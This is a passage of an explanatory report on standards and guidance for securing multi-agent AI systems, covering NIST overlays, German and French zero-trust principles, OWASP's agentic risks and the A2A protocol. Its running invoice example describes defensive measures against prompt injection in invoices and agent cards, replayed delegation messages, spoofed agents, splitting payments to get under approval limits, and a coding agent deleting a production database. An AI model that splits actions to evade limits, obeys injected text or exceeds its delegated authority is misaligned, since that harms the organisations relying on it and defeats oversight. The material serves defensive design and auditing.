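Gradient Institute found no comprehensive standards for evaluating multi-agent systems and no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. In the United States, NIST is working on both problems. One project adapts its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and another covers how agents can prove who they are and whom they act for. By early December 2026, neither had produced a control written for a delegation chain, but the published drafts and comments indicate roughly what such a control would need.

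### What an overlay changes

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, has more than 1,000 controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a control), and no organisation applies them all. NIST sorts many of them into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, where impact is the harm a breach would do. An overlay adjusts the selection for one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay developers can select controls, modify them, add guidance on applying them and set parameters that the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

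One existing overlay covers industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery. Office computers should lock their screens when idle, but the overlay warns against locking screens where operators must respond immediately, because a lock could be dangerous when, for example, an operator needs to stop a runaway pump. *Navigating the NIST industrial control systems overlay* (2023), a US government guide, tells people who manage IT systems in factories and laboratories that they probably need to apply overlays.

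NIST started COSAIS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) in August 2025 and renamed it COSIS in October 2026. NIST proposed that it cover five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI development.

An annotated outline from NIST (2026) shows what the entries could look like for predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when machines will break down. Each entry names a control and lists the assumptions behind it, the changes to it and the attacks it addresses. The entry for least privilege, AC-6, applies the control to AI agents as well as people. It suggests organisations consider giving training pipelines, model services and monitoring agents separate identities.

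The changes add explanation to all 11 example controls and a parameter to one of them (scan for vulnerabilities at deployment and after significant changes to the model), but no new requirements. Explanations in the catalogue are guidance, so an auditor could not fail an organisation for ignoring the sentence about unshared identities. NIST describes the examples as illustrative, and the agent volume may go further. If it doesn't, auditing an organisation against it will be little easier than auditing against a list of good practices.

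### The multi-agent overlay is last in line

NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST instead promised drafts of the first two volumes, an overview and the predictive AI overlay, by the end of June 2026. The project page, which NIST last updated on 20 October, still listed only the concept paper and the outline.

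NIST now plans to cover single-agent and multi-agent systems in one volume, NISTIR 8605D, the last of five. It intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Covering both types of system together makes sense because a payments agent needs much the same protection whether a person or an orchestrator gives it instructions. NISTIR 8605D would still need separate rules for what agents accept from each other.

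NIST's working definition of a multi-agent system may be too narrow for some of those rules, because it describes agents that work "in concert" and "operate cooperatively". This fits the three invoice agents, but not a purchasing agent negotiating with an unknown seller's agent. An overlay for cooperative agents could leave out controls against an agent that falsely reports finishing a job.

NIST builds the overlays by matching known attacks from its taxonomy with controls. This method could also miss failures that involve no attack, such as IMDA's example of a refund agent and a revenue agent that block each other.

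The January outline uses the 2025 edition of the taxonomy. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agentic systems and indexes them separately. Comments are open until 18 December. The new edition should be a better starting point for the overlay, although its final wording is unlikely to be settled before 2027.

### Three controls applied to a delegation chain

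Until NIST publishes a draft, existing controls can show what a multi-agent overlay would have to add. The table applies three of them to the invoice system, where the manager may approve payments of up to $5,000. The second column paraphrases the catalogue's requirements. The additions and tests are illustrations, not NIST proposals.

| Control | Existing requirement | Illustrative addition | Possible audit test |
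|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | The system enforces approved authorisations | The bank connection checks every grant in the chain and the total already spent | Request one payment of $40,000, then eight of $5,000 |
| IA-9, service identification and authentication | Software services that the organisation specifies prove their identity before communicating | The specified services include every agent and sub-agent, each with its own key | Check whether a new sub-agent can use its parent's key |
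| AU-3, content of audit records | Records show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what result and who or what was involved | Records also show who started the task, each agent in the chain and the grant it used | Trace a payment chosen at random back to a person |

AC-3 requires a system to enforce whatever policy its owner sets. If that policy is that the payments agent pays whatever the orchestrator requests, the $40,000 payment complies. The overlay would therefore have to specify how authority passes from one agent to the next.

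One way is to treat each grant as a set of permitted actions. If *G*₀ is everything the manager may do and *G*₁ to *Gₙ* are the grants passed down the chain, the last agent may do only what all of them permit: *G*₀ ∩ *G*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Gₙ*. Adding an agent can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

However, this rule applies to one action at a time. An orchestrator could split the $40,000 bill into eight payments of $5,000, each of which the manager may approve. The stock agent in Gradient Institute's example got around an approval rule in the same way. To prevent this, the bank connection has to keep a running total for the manager or the invoice, and agents must not be able to edit that total.

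Current technology supports part of this. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to another, usually through a digital pass called a token. An extension for exchanging tokens can list the agents that handled a request earlier, but only as background information. The receiving service must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the agent now making the request. An orchestrator's limit that is tighter than the manager's takes effect only if someone writes it into the new token.

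A multi-agent overlay would have to add the identification control IA-9. COSAIS assumes that an organisation has already applied the moderate baseline, but IA-9 is not in any baseline. IA-2, which is in all of them, links each user to the processes acting for that user, but does not require the organisation to tell those processes apart. Under IA-2 alone, a company could know that something acted for the manager without knowing which agent it was. The January outline proposes no identification controls. That is reasonable for a system that forecasts breakdowns but would be a serious omission for agents.

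The addition to audit records would be the easiest to make because the moderate baseline already includes an enhancement to AU-3 that requires any additional information the organisation specifies. The overlay could specify the delegation chain. Signed requests would take more work because the control for non-repudiation, AU-10, is only in the high baseline. An organisation that meets only the moderate baseline may therefore have complete logs that would not serve as proof to an outsider.

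None of these additions would stop the forged $4,200 invoice. The most relevant control NIST is considering for predictive AI is SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources, approved formats or both. A multi-agent overlay would have to require that account numbers come from a trusted source.

### Who an agent is acting for

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) works with companies to demonstrate how to apply security standards. On 5 February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked what information an agent's identity should contain and which standards could support it. NIST also asked how agent architectures differ from microservices, in which many small programs call each other. One difference is that a programmer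 usually decides which microservices call each other, while an agent may choose what to call as it runs.

The paper also asked whether an agent's identity should be temporary or persistent. TinyFish, which builds web agents, contrasts an agent that checks a price for 30 seconds with one that monitors thousands of listings for weeks and accumulates permissions. A multi-agent system can contain both kinds if a long-running orchestrator creates a new sub-agent for each price check.

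The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST used them for its August blog post, *Back to the Future*, which warns people against repeating old mistakes by sharing their passwords with agents, issuing credentials that last too long, granting broad access and relying too much on human approval. Once a user has shared a password, an outside company may be unable to tell the user from an agent.

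A bearer token, a common type of credential, works for anyone who holds it, so each agent that handles one is another place where an attacker could steal it. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a private key. If an orchestrator forwards such a token to a payments agent, the agent can't use it without the orchestrator's key and has to obtain its own token. That exchange is a good point to narrow the permission and record the delegation. NIST also points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents and help narrow it at each step.

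Some readers replied under the post that identity standards leave a more basic problem unsolved. One argued that every agent in a chain can have a known identity and valid permission while the work still departs from what the user authorised. Hushmesh, a cryptographic identity company, said that anyone relying on another organisation's agent also relies on that organisation's staff, infrastructure and handling of keys, and that these dependencies grow with each organisation added to the chain. Hushmesh has a commercial interest because it is developing a product to address this problem, but Gradient Institute's analysis of agents from different organisations supports the concern.

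NIST's centre for AI standards, then called CAISI, had separately issued a request for information on agent security in January, with replies due by 9 March. In its reply, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online login, described a gap between what people and agents expect of identity systems and what organisations have installed. For example, an agent might need to check whether it may pay a particular invoice for a particular manager, when the system can only confirm whether it may use the bank connection.

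SpruceID, which sells identity software, proposed that an agent needing more permission should ask a human or another authorised agent, in a request that can be understood on its own. A reviewer could then see the manager's $5,000 limit next to the $40,000 bill without reading the agents' conversation. Letting another agent approve the request brings back the risk of correlated failure.

The same centre runs the AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. The initiative does not set requirements. The centre has since changed its name. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives the centre's definition of agents, which includes systems with several orchestrated sub-agents.

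The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments on its concept paper, but the project is still at an early stage. Galluzzo's November session described a planned demonstration of agent identity, while the project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists as an open question whether a demonstration is the best approach. In October the team published a second blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The only finished guidance in the table below is NIST (2026), which covers protecting tokens and is not specific to agents.

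| Work | Published so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Control overlays | Concept paper (14 August 2025), outline for predictive AI (8 January 2026) | First drafts, now overdue |
| Taxonomy of attacks | Draft focused on agentic systems (9 November 2026) | Comments close on 18 December 2026 |
| Request for information on agent security | Request (January 2026) | Closed on 9 March 2026 |
| Agent identity project | Concept paper (5 February 2026), summary of comments, two blog posts | Decide the scope and draft a project description |
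| Protection of tokens | Final guidelines (15 September 2026) | – |

### What auditors gain and what it costs

The Five Eyes guidance recommends "recorded grant chains" without specifying what a record should contain. One auditor might accept a log that names the orchestrator, while another might expect it to name the manager. An overlay could settle this by listing the required fields. SP 800-53's companion volume sets out what auditors should determine for each control by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the system. Many organisations already use these procedures, so they would not need a new kind of audit for agents. Digital Health Insights, a health technology publication, suggests that hospitals and insurers could use the overlays to compare their safeguards with a recognised federal standard.

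Exact fields also let software check every record. If 2% of payments have an incomplete chain, an auditor who reads 25 payments chosen at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no incomplete chains. A program could check all the payments overnight, but only if someone has defined "complete".

Agreeing on such definitions takes time. Even if NIST finishes the agent overlay at the start of 2027, more than 16 months will have passed since the concept paper, and agents may work differently by then. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes one group's warning to NIST that infrequently updated frameworks will struggle to keep pace with interconnected systems. The group asked for early standards and frequent revisions. However, each revision may force organisations to change their systems and auditors to change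 their tests.

The overlays also assume that safeguards such as access control and incident response are already in place, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The moderate baseline contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements, far more than most small companies with three invoice agents could manage. NIST has asked for alternatives to assuming existing safeguards, and it says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. A small company could therefore adopt only the three controls in the example, but that would not show its customers that it meets the whole overlay.

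NIST also has to decide which values in its controls to set itself. If each organisation chooses how long an agent's grant of authority lasts, one could choose a year and pass its audit by enforcing that limit. If NIST sets the limit at an hour, auditors can compare organisations more easily, but long-running agents have to keep renewing their authority. NIST could also set short limits only for irreversible actions, such as payments, and let organisations choose the rest if they give a reason that an auditor can challenge.

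## Germany, France and other national agencies

*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, a joint paper by Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI, is subtitled "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems". It gives system architects, operators and public authorities six principles for systems built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind most agents, but leaves the choice of technology open. ANSSI's publications page, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, dates the paper to 11 August 2025, three days before NIST's concept paper on overlays and ten weeks before Singapore's draft Addendum.

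Zero trust starts from the assumption that an attacker is already inside the network. Every user, device and program therefore gets only the rights it needs and must show that each request is authorized.

NIST has extended zero trust to programs that call each other in the cloud, according to *Attestation is All You Need* (2026). For agents, zero trust means that a payments agent, for example, should not accept a request just because the sender belongs to the same system.

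BSI and ANSSI want to reduce the risk of evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. In the invoice system, an instruction hidden in an email would be evasion, and a false supplier record planted in the agents' shared memory would be poisoning. It would be a privacy attack if an outside billing agent got the retrieval agent to reveal other suppliers' prices.

### Six principles for dealing with another agent

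In *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, a talk on international cooperation, BSI official Kühn (2025) says the paper gives risk scenarios and specific countermeasures for each principle. The invoice examples below are illustrations.

The first controls are authentication, which establishes which agent is calling, and authorisation, which determines what it may ask for. Three agents can send requests in six directions, but the invoice system needs only two, from the orchestrator to each of the others. The company can block the other four so that a hijacked retrieval agent cannot request a payment directly. With ten agents, one of them an orchestrator, it would allow 9 directions out of 90. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because if the payments agent judges whether a request is legitimate, the request's wording may persuade it.

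The second principle is to restrict inputs and outputs. A message between agents is one agent's output and another's input, so the company can check it at either end. A hijacked agent may skip the check on its own output, so the receiver, or software between the two, has to check the message too. Output checks also help prevent leaks. For example, the retrieval agent might write to a supplier's billing agent in a fixed format that includes a ten-digit reference number. The format has no room for a sentence, but a hijacked agent could put half of a 16-digit card number in that field and send the other half in the next message. The company can prevent this by having software fill in the reference number from the company's records.

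Sandboxing means running a program in a closed environment that limits what it can reach. Suppose the retrieval agent reads 40 invoices in one session and the third contains a hidden instruction. That instruction can influence how the agent reads the remaining 37. If the company starts a fresh copy of the agent for each invoice, with no shared memory, the instruction reaches only one copy. However, each copy reads only one invoice, so other software has to check afterwards whether two invoices charge for the same work. As with the isolation that the Five Eyes agencies recommend, each copy's results can still mislead the next agent.

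The fourth principle combines monitoring, reporting and controlling. Monitoring the messages between agents is hard because nearly all of them are harmless. If a system's agents exchange 10,000 messages a day and two are malicious, a monitor that catches 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms a day and about two real ones. If only 5% of messages go to agents that can spend money or delete data, the company could investigate the alarms on those messages first, and about five of them a day would be false.

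Controlling means stepping in, for example by cutting off an agent that behaves oddly. An automatic cut-off is fast, but an attacker could trigger it by sending text to a healthy agent to make its behaviour look suspicious. An interruption is usually tolerable for supplier payments, since most invoices can wait a day, but a hospital whose agents order medicines would need a backup.

Threat intelligence is information about current attacks, such as the names of malicious tools. For agents, it could include a list of agents that other companies have caught cheating. Such lists work best against attackers who repeat themselves. A filter could easily have caught the 60 duplicate posts from one account on Moltbook, but an attacker with a language model can reword an instruction thousands of times. Reports on prompt injection also tend to quote the malicious text, and an agent that reads the report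 might obey it. It is safer to give the lists to ordinary software and the full reports to people.

The last principle, awareness, concerns the people who work with the agents. An employee who sees "supplier verified" on an approval screen may assume that the system checked the account number against the supplier records, when the retrieval agent only matched the supplier's name. Training can teach employees to ask what "verified" means, but a screen that shows where each fact came from would probably help more.

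### What zero trust cannot remove

Like mutual TLS, the identity checks in zero trust do little against a hijacked agent. *Attestation is All You Need*, a paper about agents on supercomputers, makes this point about existing zero-trust systems, which focus on who is making a request and in what context. The Franco-German principles are broader because they also include sandboxing and restrictions on messages, which limit what a hijacked agent can do.

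The forged invoice is a different problem because it involves no hijacking. The payments agent has to rely on some record of the supplier's account number, so it cannot operate with zero trust.

BSI and ANSSI recommend human oversight as well as technical measures. According to Kühn's summary of the paper, blindly trusting a model's output is dangerous, and running a system fully autonomously without human oversight is not advisable. ANSSI advises keeping critical decisions under human supervision and making the system's decision-making transparent. The Five Eyes agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

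Transparency is harder to achieve with several agents. In the forged invoice example, the payments agent can truthfully explain that it paid the account in the request, the orchestrator that it passed on the number it received, and the retrieval agent that it copied the number from the invoice. A reviewer has to compare all three explanations to see that no agent checked the number.

Zero trust between companies raises further difficulties, because two companies can verify each other's agents only if they already trust the same kind of proof. In Gradient Institute's terms, they need federated governance. BSI's position paper on zero trust in general also looks at the first approaches to using it across organisations, according to NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, a notice on a German government site.

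The joint paper is voluntary and names no technologies, so two companies could follow all six principles and end up with very different protection. An auditor could still test some of the principles, for example by sending a request in one of the four blocked directions and checking that it fails. The company would first have to set a target for threat intelligence, such as blocking a malicious tool within 24 hours of a published warning. Awareness is probably the hardest to audit, since course attendance is weak evidence of what people do at the approval screen.

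### Other guidance from Europe and beyond

BSI addressed prompt injection again in November 2025, in a guide to evasion attacks for developers and IT managers who run a ready-made model such as GPT. It recommends secure prompts, filters, zero trust and monitoring for anomalies, according to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*. The agency considers agents especially at risk and concedes that there is "no single bullet proof solution", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. A company running a multi-agent system should therefore plan for some injections to get past the first agent.

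More specific German advice may follow. A spokesperson said in osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw* that BSI was working on security criteria and best practices for agents. The headline is premature, since that work was still under way. Cyberagentur, a German government agency that funds security research, wants organisations to treat agents as security-critical from the start because they can trigger actions as well as recommend them. It also argues that organisations need an integrated design, not just individual security tools.

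*Security of AI Agents* (2025), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, is more explicit about hand-offs. Its chapter on safeguards in multi-agent systems includes protocols for hand-offs and checks on what one agent passes to the next.

In France, ANSSI's main guide to generative AI dates from 2024 and does not cover agents, as Campus Cyber's *Guide implémentation Sécurité IA* notes. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), published a paper in July on defending organisations against attacks that frontier AI speeds up. It is meant for national authorities, EU policymakers and others in cyberdefence, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era, the view of ENISA* (2026). Neither document gives companies rules on what an agent, such as one that handles payments, should accept from an orchestrator.

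The UK and Canada both signed the Five Eyes guidance, and the UK's NCSC added its interim blog post in August 2026. The Five Eyes guidance also lists as a resource EN 304 223, a European standard from the standards body ETSI that sets baseline requirements for AI security. The standard covers AI systems from design to disposal but has no requirements specifically for agents that delegate to each other. The closest rule is that an AI system should have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and that someone should assess the risk of granting them. A company could apply this rule to each agent separately to limit what the payments agent can do at the bank, but the company would still need its own rule for which requests that agent accepts.

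The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have developed a "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of the components in a system, which ANSSI says was published in May 2026. If a supplier's list names the underlying model, a bank can check whether the screening agent it buys runs on the same model as its own risk agent. A shared model would make the two agents more likely to fail together.

### Shared advice and shared authors

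The Franco-German, Singaporean and Five Eyes documents all recommend verifying each agent's identity, giving it few access rights and keeping people in charge of critical decisions. These are older security practices that the agencies have applied to agents. They are easy to adopt because most organisations already have the staff and software for access control.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of these agencies write guidance together. The same advice in three countries' guidance may not come from three separate assessments. Kühn lists BSI's joint publications, which include guidelines on secure AI development led by the UK and the US in 2023 and advice on using AI led by Australia in 2024. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) builds on the 2023 guidelines, and its co-signers include the German, British and South Korean agencies.

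Advice on how agents rely on each other has spread much less. Taint tracing comes from Singapore, STPA from the Five Eyes agencies, and the three tiers of governance from the Australian report. Structured messages appear in both Singapore's and Australia's documents, but Singapore's IMDA had drawn on Gradient Institute's earlier work. There is too little data on real failures to say yet which method works best, but a company can combine them.

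The documents also differ on how much to expect of human reviewers. BSI and ANSSI want people to supervise critical decisions, while NIST's August blog post warns against relying too much on human approval. A company can follow both recommendations if it requires human approval for only a few irreversible actions. But zero trust requires a decision on every request, and a company that cannot express its rules in software will be tempted to pass doubtful requests to staff.

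## What industry groups and vendors recommend

BSI and ANSSI want a company to check every request between its agents, but they leave the choice of technology open. Industry groups and vendors are more specific, and publish message formats, code for signing messages, and lists of attacks on messages between agents. A developer building the invoice system would probably use these more often than any government document.

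### OWASP on messages, cascades and rogue agents

*Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, OWASP's main catalogue of threats to agents, was the first guide in its series on the subject. The April 2025 multi-agent guide applies the same threats to systems in which several agents work together. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) condensed its material into the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP says more than 100 people contributed to the list.

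Three entries in the OWASP Agentic Top 10 matter most for multi-agent systems. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises ASI07, "insecure inter-agent communication", as covering messages that agents exchange without encryption, authentication or a check on their meaning. ASI08 covers cascading failures, in which a fault or attack spreads from one agent to others. ASI10 covers rogue agents, which drift outside their intended scope. Fidelis Security explains that the drift may start with a compromise or emerge on its own. The Five Eyes agencies use "rogue agent" only for a compromised agent, so a contract that uses the term should define it.

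Encryption and signatures cannot stop a cascade that starts with an accidental error, such as a batch of misread invoices, but the company can limit the damage by capping payments. If the payments agent makes 20 payments a minute and staff need 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, it will have made 300 payments. If the bank connection allows only 30 payments an hour without a person's approval, only 30 will go through in that time.

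OWASP says in its announcement that the ten risks are not theoretical. Its example for rogue agents is the "Replit meltdown" of 2025, in which a single coding agent deleted a user's production database. OWASP cites no incident there for ASI07 or ASI08, so the announcement adds little to the scarce evidence on how often agents fail together.

### One entry from attack to mitigation

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* lists several attack patterns for insecure communication. In one, an attacker replays an old delegation message to restore access that its sender has since lost.

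Suppose the orchestrator sends the payments agent a message on Monday saying that the office manager may approve payments of up to $5,000. On Wednesday the manager changes jobs and loses that right. An attacker then breaks into the message queue, the program that holds messages until the receiver is ready. On Thursday the attacker resends Monday's message, and the payments agent restores the manager's authority. If the attacker also has the manager's password, the attacker can now approve payments.

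Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* gives four mitigations for ASI07, and they differ in how much they help here:

- Mutual TLS protects the connections to the queue, but the attacker is already inside the queue.
- A signature stops the attacker from changing $5,000 to $50,000, but Monday's message still has a valid signature if the attacker leaves it alone.
- Replay protection stops the attack, because Monday's message has expired and the payments agent has already seen its number.
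- Authenticated discovery, or verifying an agent's identity when first finding it, would matter only if the attacker had lured the orchestrator to a fake payments agent.

This is detailed enough to guide a design, though the developer still has to choose the values. If messages expire after ten minutes, the payments agent needs to store each message number for just ten minutes. But if it stores them only in memory, a restart erases them, and an attacker could then replay a recent message.

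A duplicate request may also be legitimate, for example when an orchestrator resends it because the reply was lost. The payments agent should then return the result of the first request. If it returned only an error, the orchestrator could not determine whether the payment had gone through.

None of the four mitigations would help if the orchestrator had missed the manager's job change and sent a new message on Thursday. To catch that, the bank connection has to look up the manager's current limit before each payment.

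### MAESTRO's seven layers

The Cloud Security Alliance published its MAESTRO framework in February 2025. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, reviewed six older threat modelling methods and found gaps in all of them. Microsoft's STRIDE, for example, sorts threats into six types, such as spoofing and tampering, but does not explicitly cover how agents affect each other. MAESTRO keeps the older categories and divides an agentic system into seven layers. An analyst looks for threats in each layer, then for attacks that cross between layers.

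*Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, April 2025) applies the method to A2A. One threat it describes is a malicious server that poses as a trusted company. The server exploits the agent card, a file in which an agent describes its skills, its web address and how others should log in. Before the orchestrator asks a supplier's billing agent about an invoice, it fetches that agent's card. An attacker can publish a false card with the supplier's name and logo.

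Huang and Habler place this threat in layer 3. The last column of the table extends it to the other layers, with the invoice system as an example.

| Layer | What it covers | How the fake billing agent could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language models behind the agents | Its reply contains a hidden instruction, and the orchestrator's model obeys |
| 2. Data operations | The data that agents store and exchange | It collects the company's invoice details and returns a false account number |
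| 3. Agent frameworks | A2A, agent cards and the code that handles messages | The orchestrator accepts the false card |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and networks | A false network record sends the orchestrator to the attacker's server |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and monitoring | The logs show a normal conversation with the supplier |
| 6. Security and compliance | Credentials, access rules and privacy | The orchestrator hands over a credential that the attacker can reuse |
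| 7. Agent ecosystem | Interactions between agents | The payments agent acts on the false account number |

This is ordinary spoofing under STRIDE, so an analyst would not need MAESTRO to identify it. MAESTRO's layers are more useful for tracing the consequences, because different teams usually manage a company's networks, logs and data.

Huang and Habler list ten mitigations for the fake server, including mutual TLS, signed cards, a trusted registry, a public log of cards and DNSSEC, which protects the system that translates web names into network addresses. They do not rank the ten or estimate their cost, and some suit the invoice company poorly. Multi-factor authentication usually needs a person to supply the second factor, and decoy servers that attract attackers are better suited to a security firm.

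The risk ratings do not help readers much with setting priorities either. Huang and Habler advise readers to start with the highest-risk threats, but they rate nine of their 14 threats as high. They do not rate the abuse of delegated authority or give an attack scenario for it. They list only three brief mitigations, which are user consent, detailed auditing and strict checks on access tokens. This threat, which covers the $40,000 payment, is one of the main problems of multi-agent systems, and MAESTRO's analysis of it is thin.

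### What A2A requires and what it leaves optional

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version, 1.0, appeared in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support the protocol, which moved to that foundation in August.

The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* marks each rule with a word such as MUST, SHOULD or MAY. A MUST is required for compliance, a SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, and a MAY is optional. These labels make the specification far easier to audit than most government guidance and make its gaps easy to see.

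| Subject | Required | Recommended | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Encrypted connections for systems in production | TLS 1.3 or later | – |
| Server's identity | – | The client checks the server's certificate | – |
| Client's identity | The server authenticates every request | Useful error messages when a login fails | Which login method to use |
| Authorisation | A check on every operation, with results limited to what the caller may see | Written documentation of the rules | The rules themselves |
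| Agent cards | Every server has a card | The client verifies at least one signature before trusting a card | Whether to sign the card |
| Logs | No sensitive data unless necessary and protected | Records of security events and sensitive operations | – |

The protocol requires a server to authenticate the orchestrator but only recommends that the orchestrator check the server's certificate. Huang and Habler's fake server exploits this gap. Mutual TLS, which would verify both identities, is not required.

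An auditor could test the authorisation rules with two accounts. The first account creates a task. The second requests that task by its number, then requests a number that does not exist. Both requests should fail with the same error, because different errors would reveal which tasks exist. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide on the foundation's website, recommends building this in from the first day.

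As with NIST's control AC-3, the authorisation check is only as good as its rules, which A2A leaves to each agent's developer. A2A also has no standard field for the manager's name or limit. Identity information is sent with the web request that carries the message, usually in a token. Developers can put extra information in a task's metadata, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes, but both agents then have to interpret it the same way.

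At least one requirement may be impossible to meet. Developers must clean content from users "to prevent injection attacks". They know how to do this for older attacks, such as database commands typed into a web form. But prompt injection has no complete defence, so if the rule also covers it, no supplier can honestly promise full compliance.

### Asking for more authority during a task

A2A gives agents a standard way to stop and ask for permission. Suppose the payments agent receives the $40,000 bill, which exceeds the manager's limit. It can change the task's status to "authorisation required" and explain what it needs. The orchestrator can then give the same status to the task it is doing for the manager. The request passes up the delegation chain until it reaches someone who can deal with it.

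The A2A specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that asked for them, over a separate secure channel. If the approval went back through the orchestrator instead, the orchestrator could read a director's credential and perhaps use it. A credential that must pass through other agents should work only for the agent that requested it.

Ghumare, who consulted the specification in August 2026, also reports that the change of status does not itself authorise anything, and that an agent must not assume a credential from one interruption covers later messages in the same task. In the invoice system, the director's approval of one $40,000 bill would therefore not cover a second bill ten minutes later.

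A2A does not determine who may approve the payment. The orchestrator can pass the request to a person or another agent, or meet it directly if it has a suitable credential. An attacker who controls the orchestrator could also mislead the director about the payment. The payments agent therefore has to check that the credential comes from someone entitled to approve that amount, and the director needs to see the bill itself as well as the orchestrator's description.

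### What a signed card proves

To sign a card, software puts its contents into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order do not affect the signature, and then signs the result with a private key. If an attacker changes one character of the billing agent's web address, the signature no longer matches the card.

The weak point is where the client gets the key to check the signature. The signature can include a web address for the key, so an attacker can write a new card, sign it with a new key, and give that key's address. A client that accepts whatever key the card points to will find the signature valid. Clients may keep their own list of trusted keys, but the protocol does not require them to.

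The table compares several checks against two versions of the fake-server attack. In one, the attacker redirects traffic from the supplier's real web address. In the other, the attacker registers a similar address, perhaps with one letter changed, and gets the orchestrator to use it.

| Check by the orchestrator | Stops a redirect from the real address? | Stops a lookalike address? |
|---|---|---|
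| The server's certificate | Yes, unless the attacker also has a certificate for that address | No, because the attacker can get a valid certificate for the lookalike |
| DNSSEC | Yes, if the redirect relies on a false network record | No, because the lookalike's record is genuine |
| Card signature, using any key the card points to | No | No |
| Card signature, using a key the supplier provided earlier | Yes | Yes |
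| Entry in a trusted registry | Yes, if the registry also lists the supplier's key | Yes, if the registry checks who is behind each agent |

The checks that work against a lookalike rely on information the company got from somewhere other than the card. The company could write a known supplier's key into the purchasing contract, but for an unknown supplier it would need a registry, and Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard one.

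The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as providing "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare's guide, on the foundation's website, is more accurate: "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity." The company still has to decide whether it wants to deal with the organisation behind the key.

Many systems may not get even the protection that signatures offer. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*, so a supplier that signs its card gets no benefit if its customers never check the signature. Ghumare considers checking cards the first security measure a developer should take.

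A card can also carry a prompt injection. Ghumare cites Palo Alto Networks for an attack that hides instructions in the card's description or examples, which the client then feeds to its own model. A signature does not help if the attacker signed the card. It is safer to have ordinary software read the web address and login method, and to keep the descriptive text away from any model that can spend money.

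### Google, Microsoft and AWS

Google, Microsoft and AWS helped found the A2A project at the Linux Foundation, and each sells a platform that supports the protocol. The second column of the table follows the Agentic AI Foundation's description, and the third shows what each service leaves to the invoice company.

| Vendor | What it supplies | What it leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A development kit for building A2A agents, and Agent Engine, Cloud Run and GKE for running them | Deciding which requests the payments agent accepts |
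| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry, where agents can offer A2A connections and find external agents | Deciding whether an external agent deserves trust |
| AWS | Bedrock AgentCore, which hosts A2A agents built with different frameworks | Agreeing rules with suppliers whose agents run elsewhere |

Unlike government guidance, these services let a developer deploy an agent and see whether it works. They also save effort, since a small company is unlikely to run servers more securely than a large cloud provider. But hosting an agent on them does not ensure that it has a sensible payment limit.

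A2A makes it easier to connect agents on different clouds, but it does not make their security settings portable. If the company moved its payments agent from AWS to Google, the messages could stay the same, but the company would have to rebuild and retest any access rules, alerts and logs that relied on AWS's own services. Controls in the company's own code, such as a limit at the bank connection, would be easier to move.

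Vendors acknowledge this division between a shared protocol and their own products. When Google announced the donation of A2A, Yina Arenas of Microsoft called open standards essential but "only part of the equation", and said Microsoft would combine them with the "enterprise-grade capabilities" that organisations need. This is a sales pitch, but a reasonable one given how much the protocol leaves unspecified.

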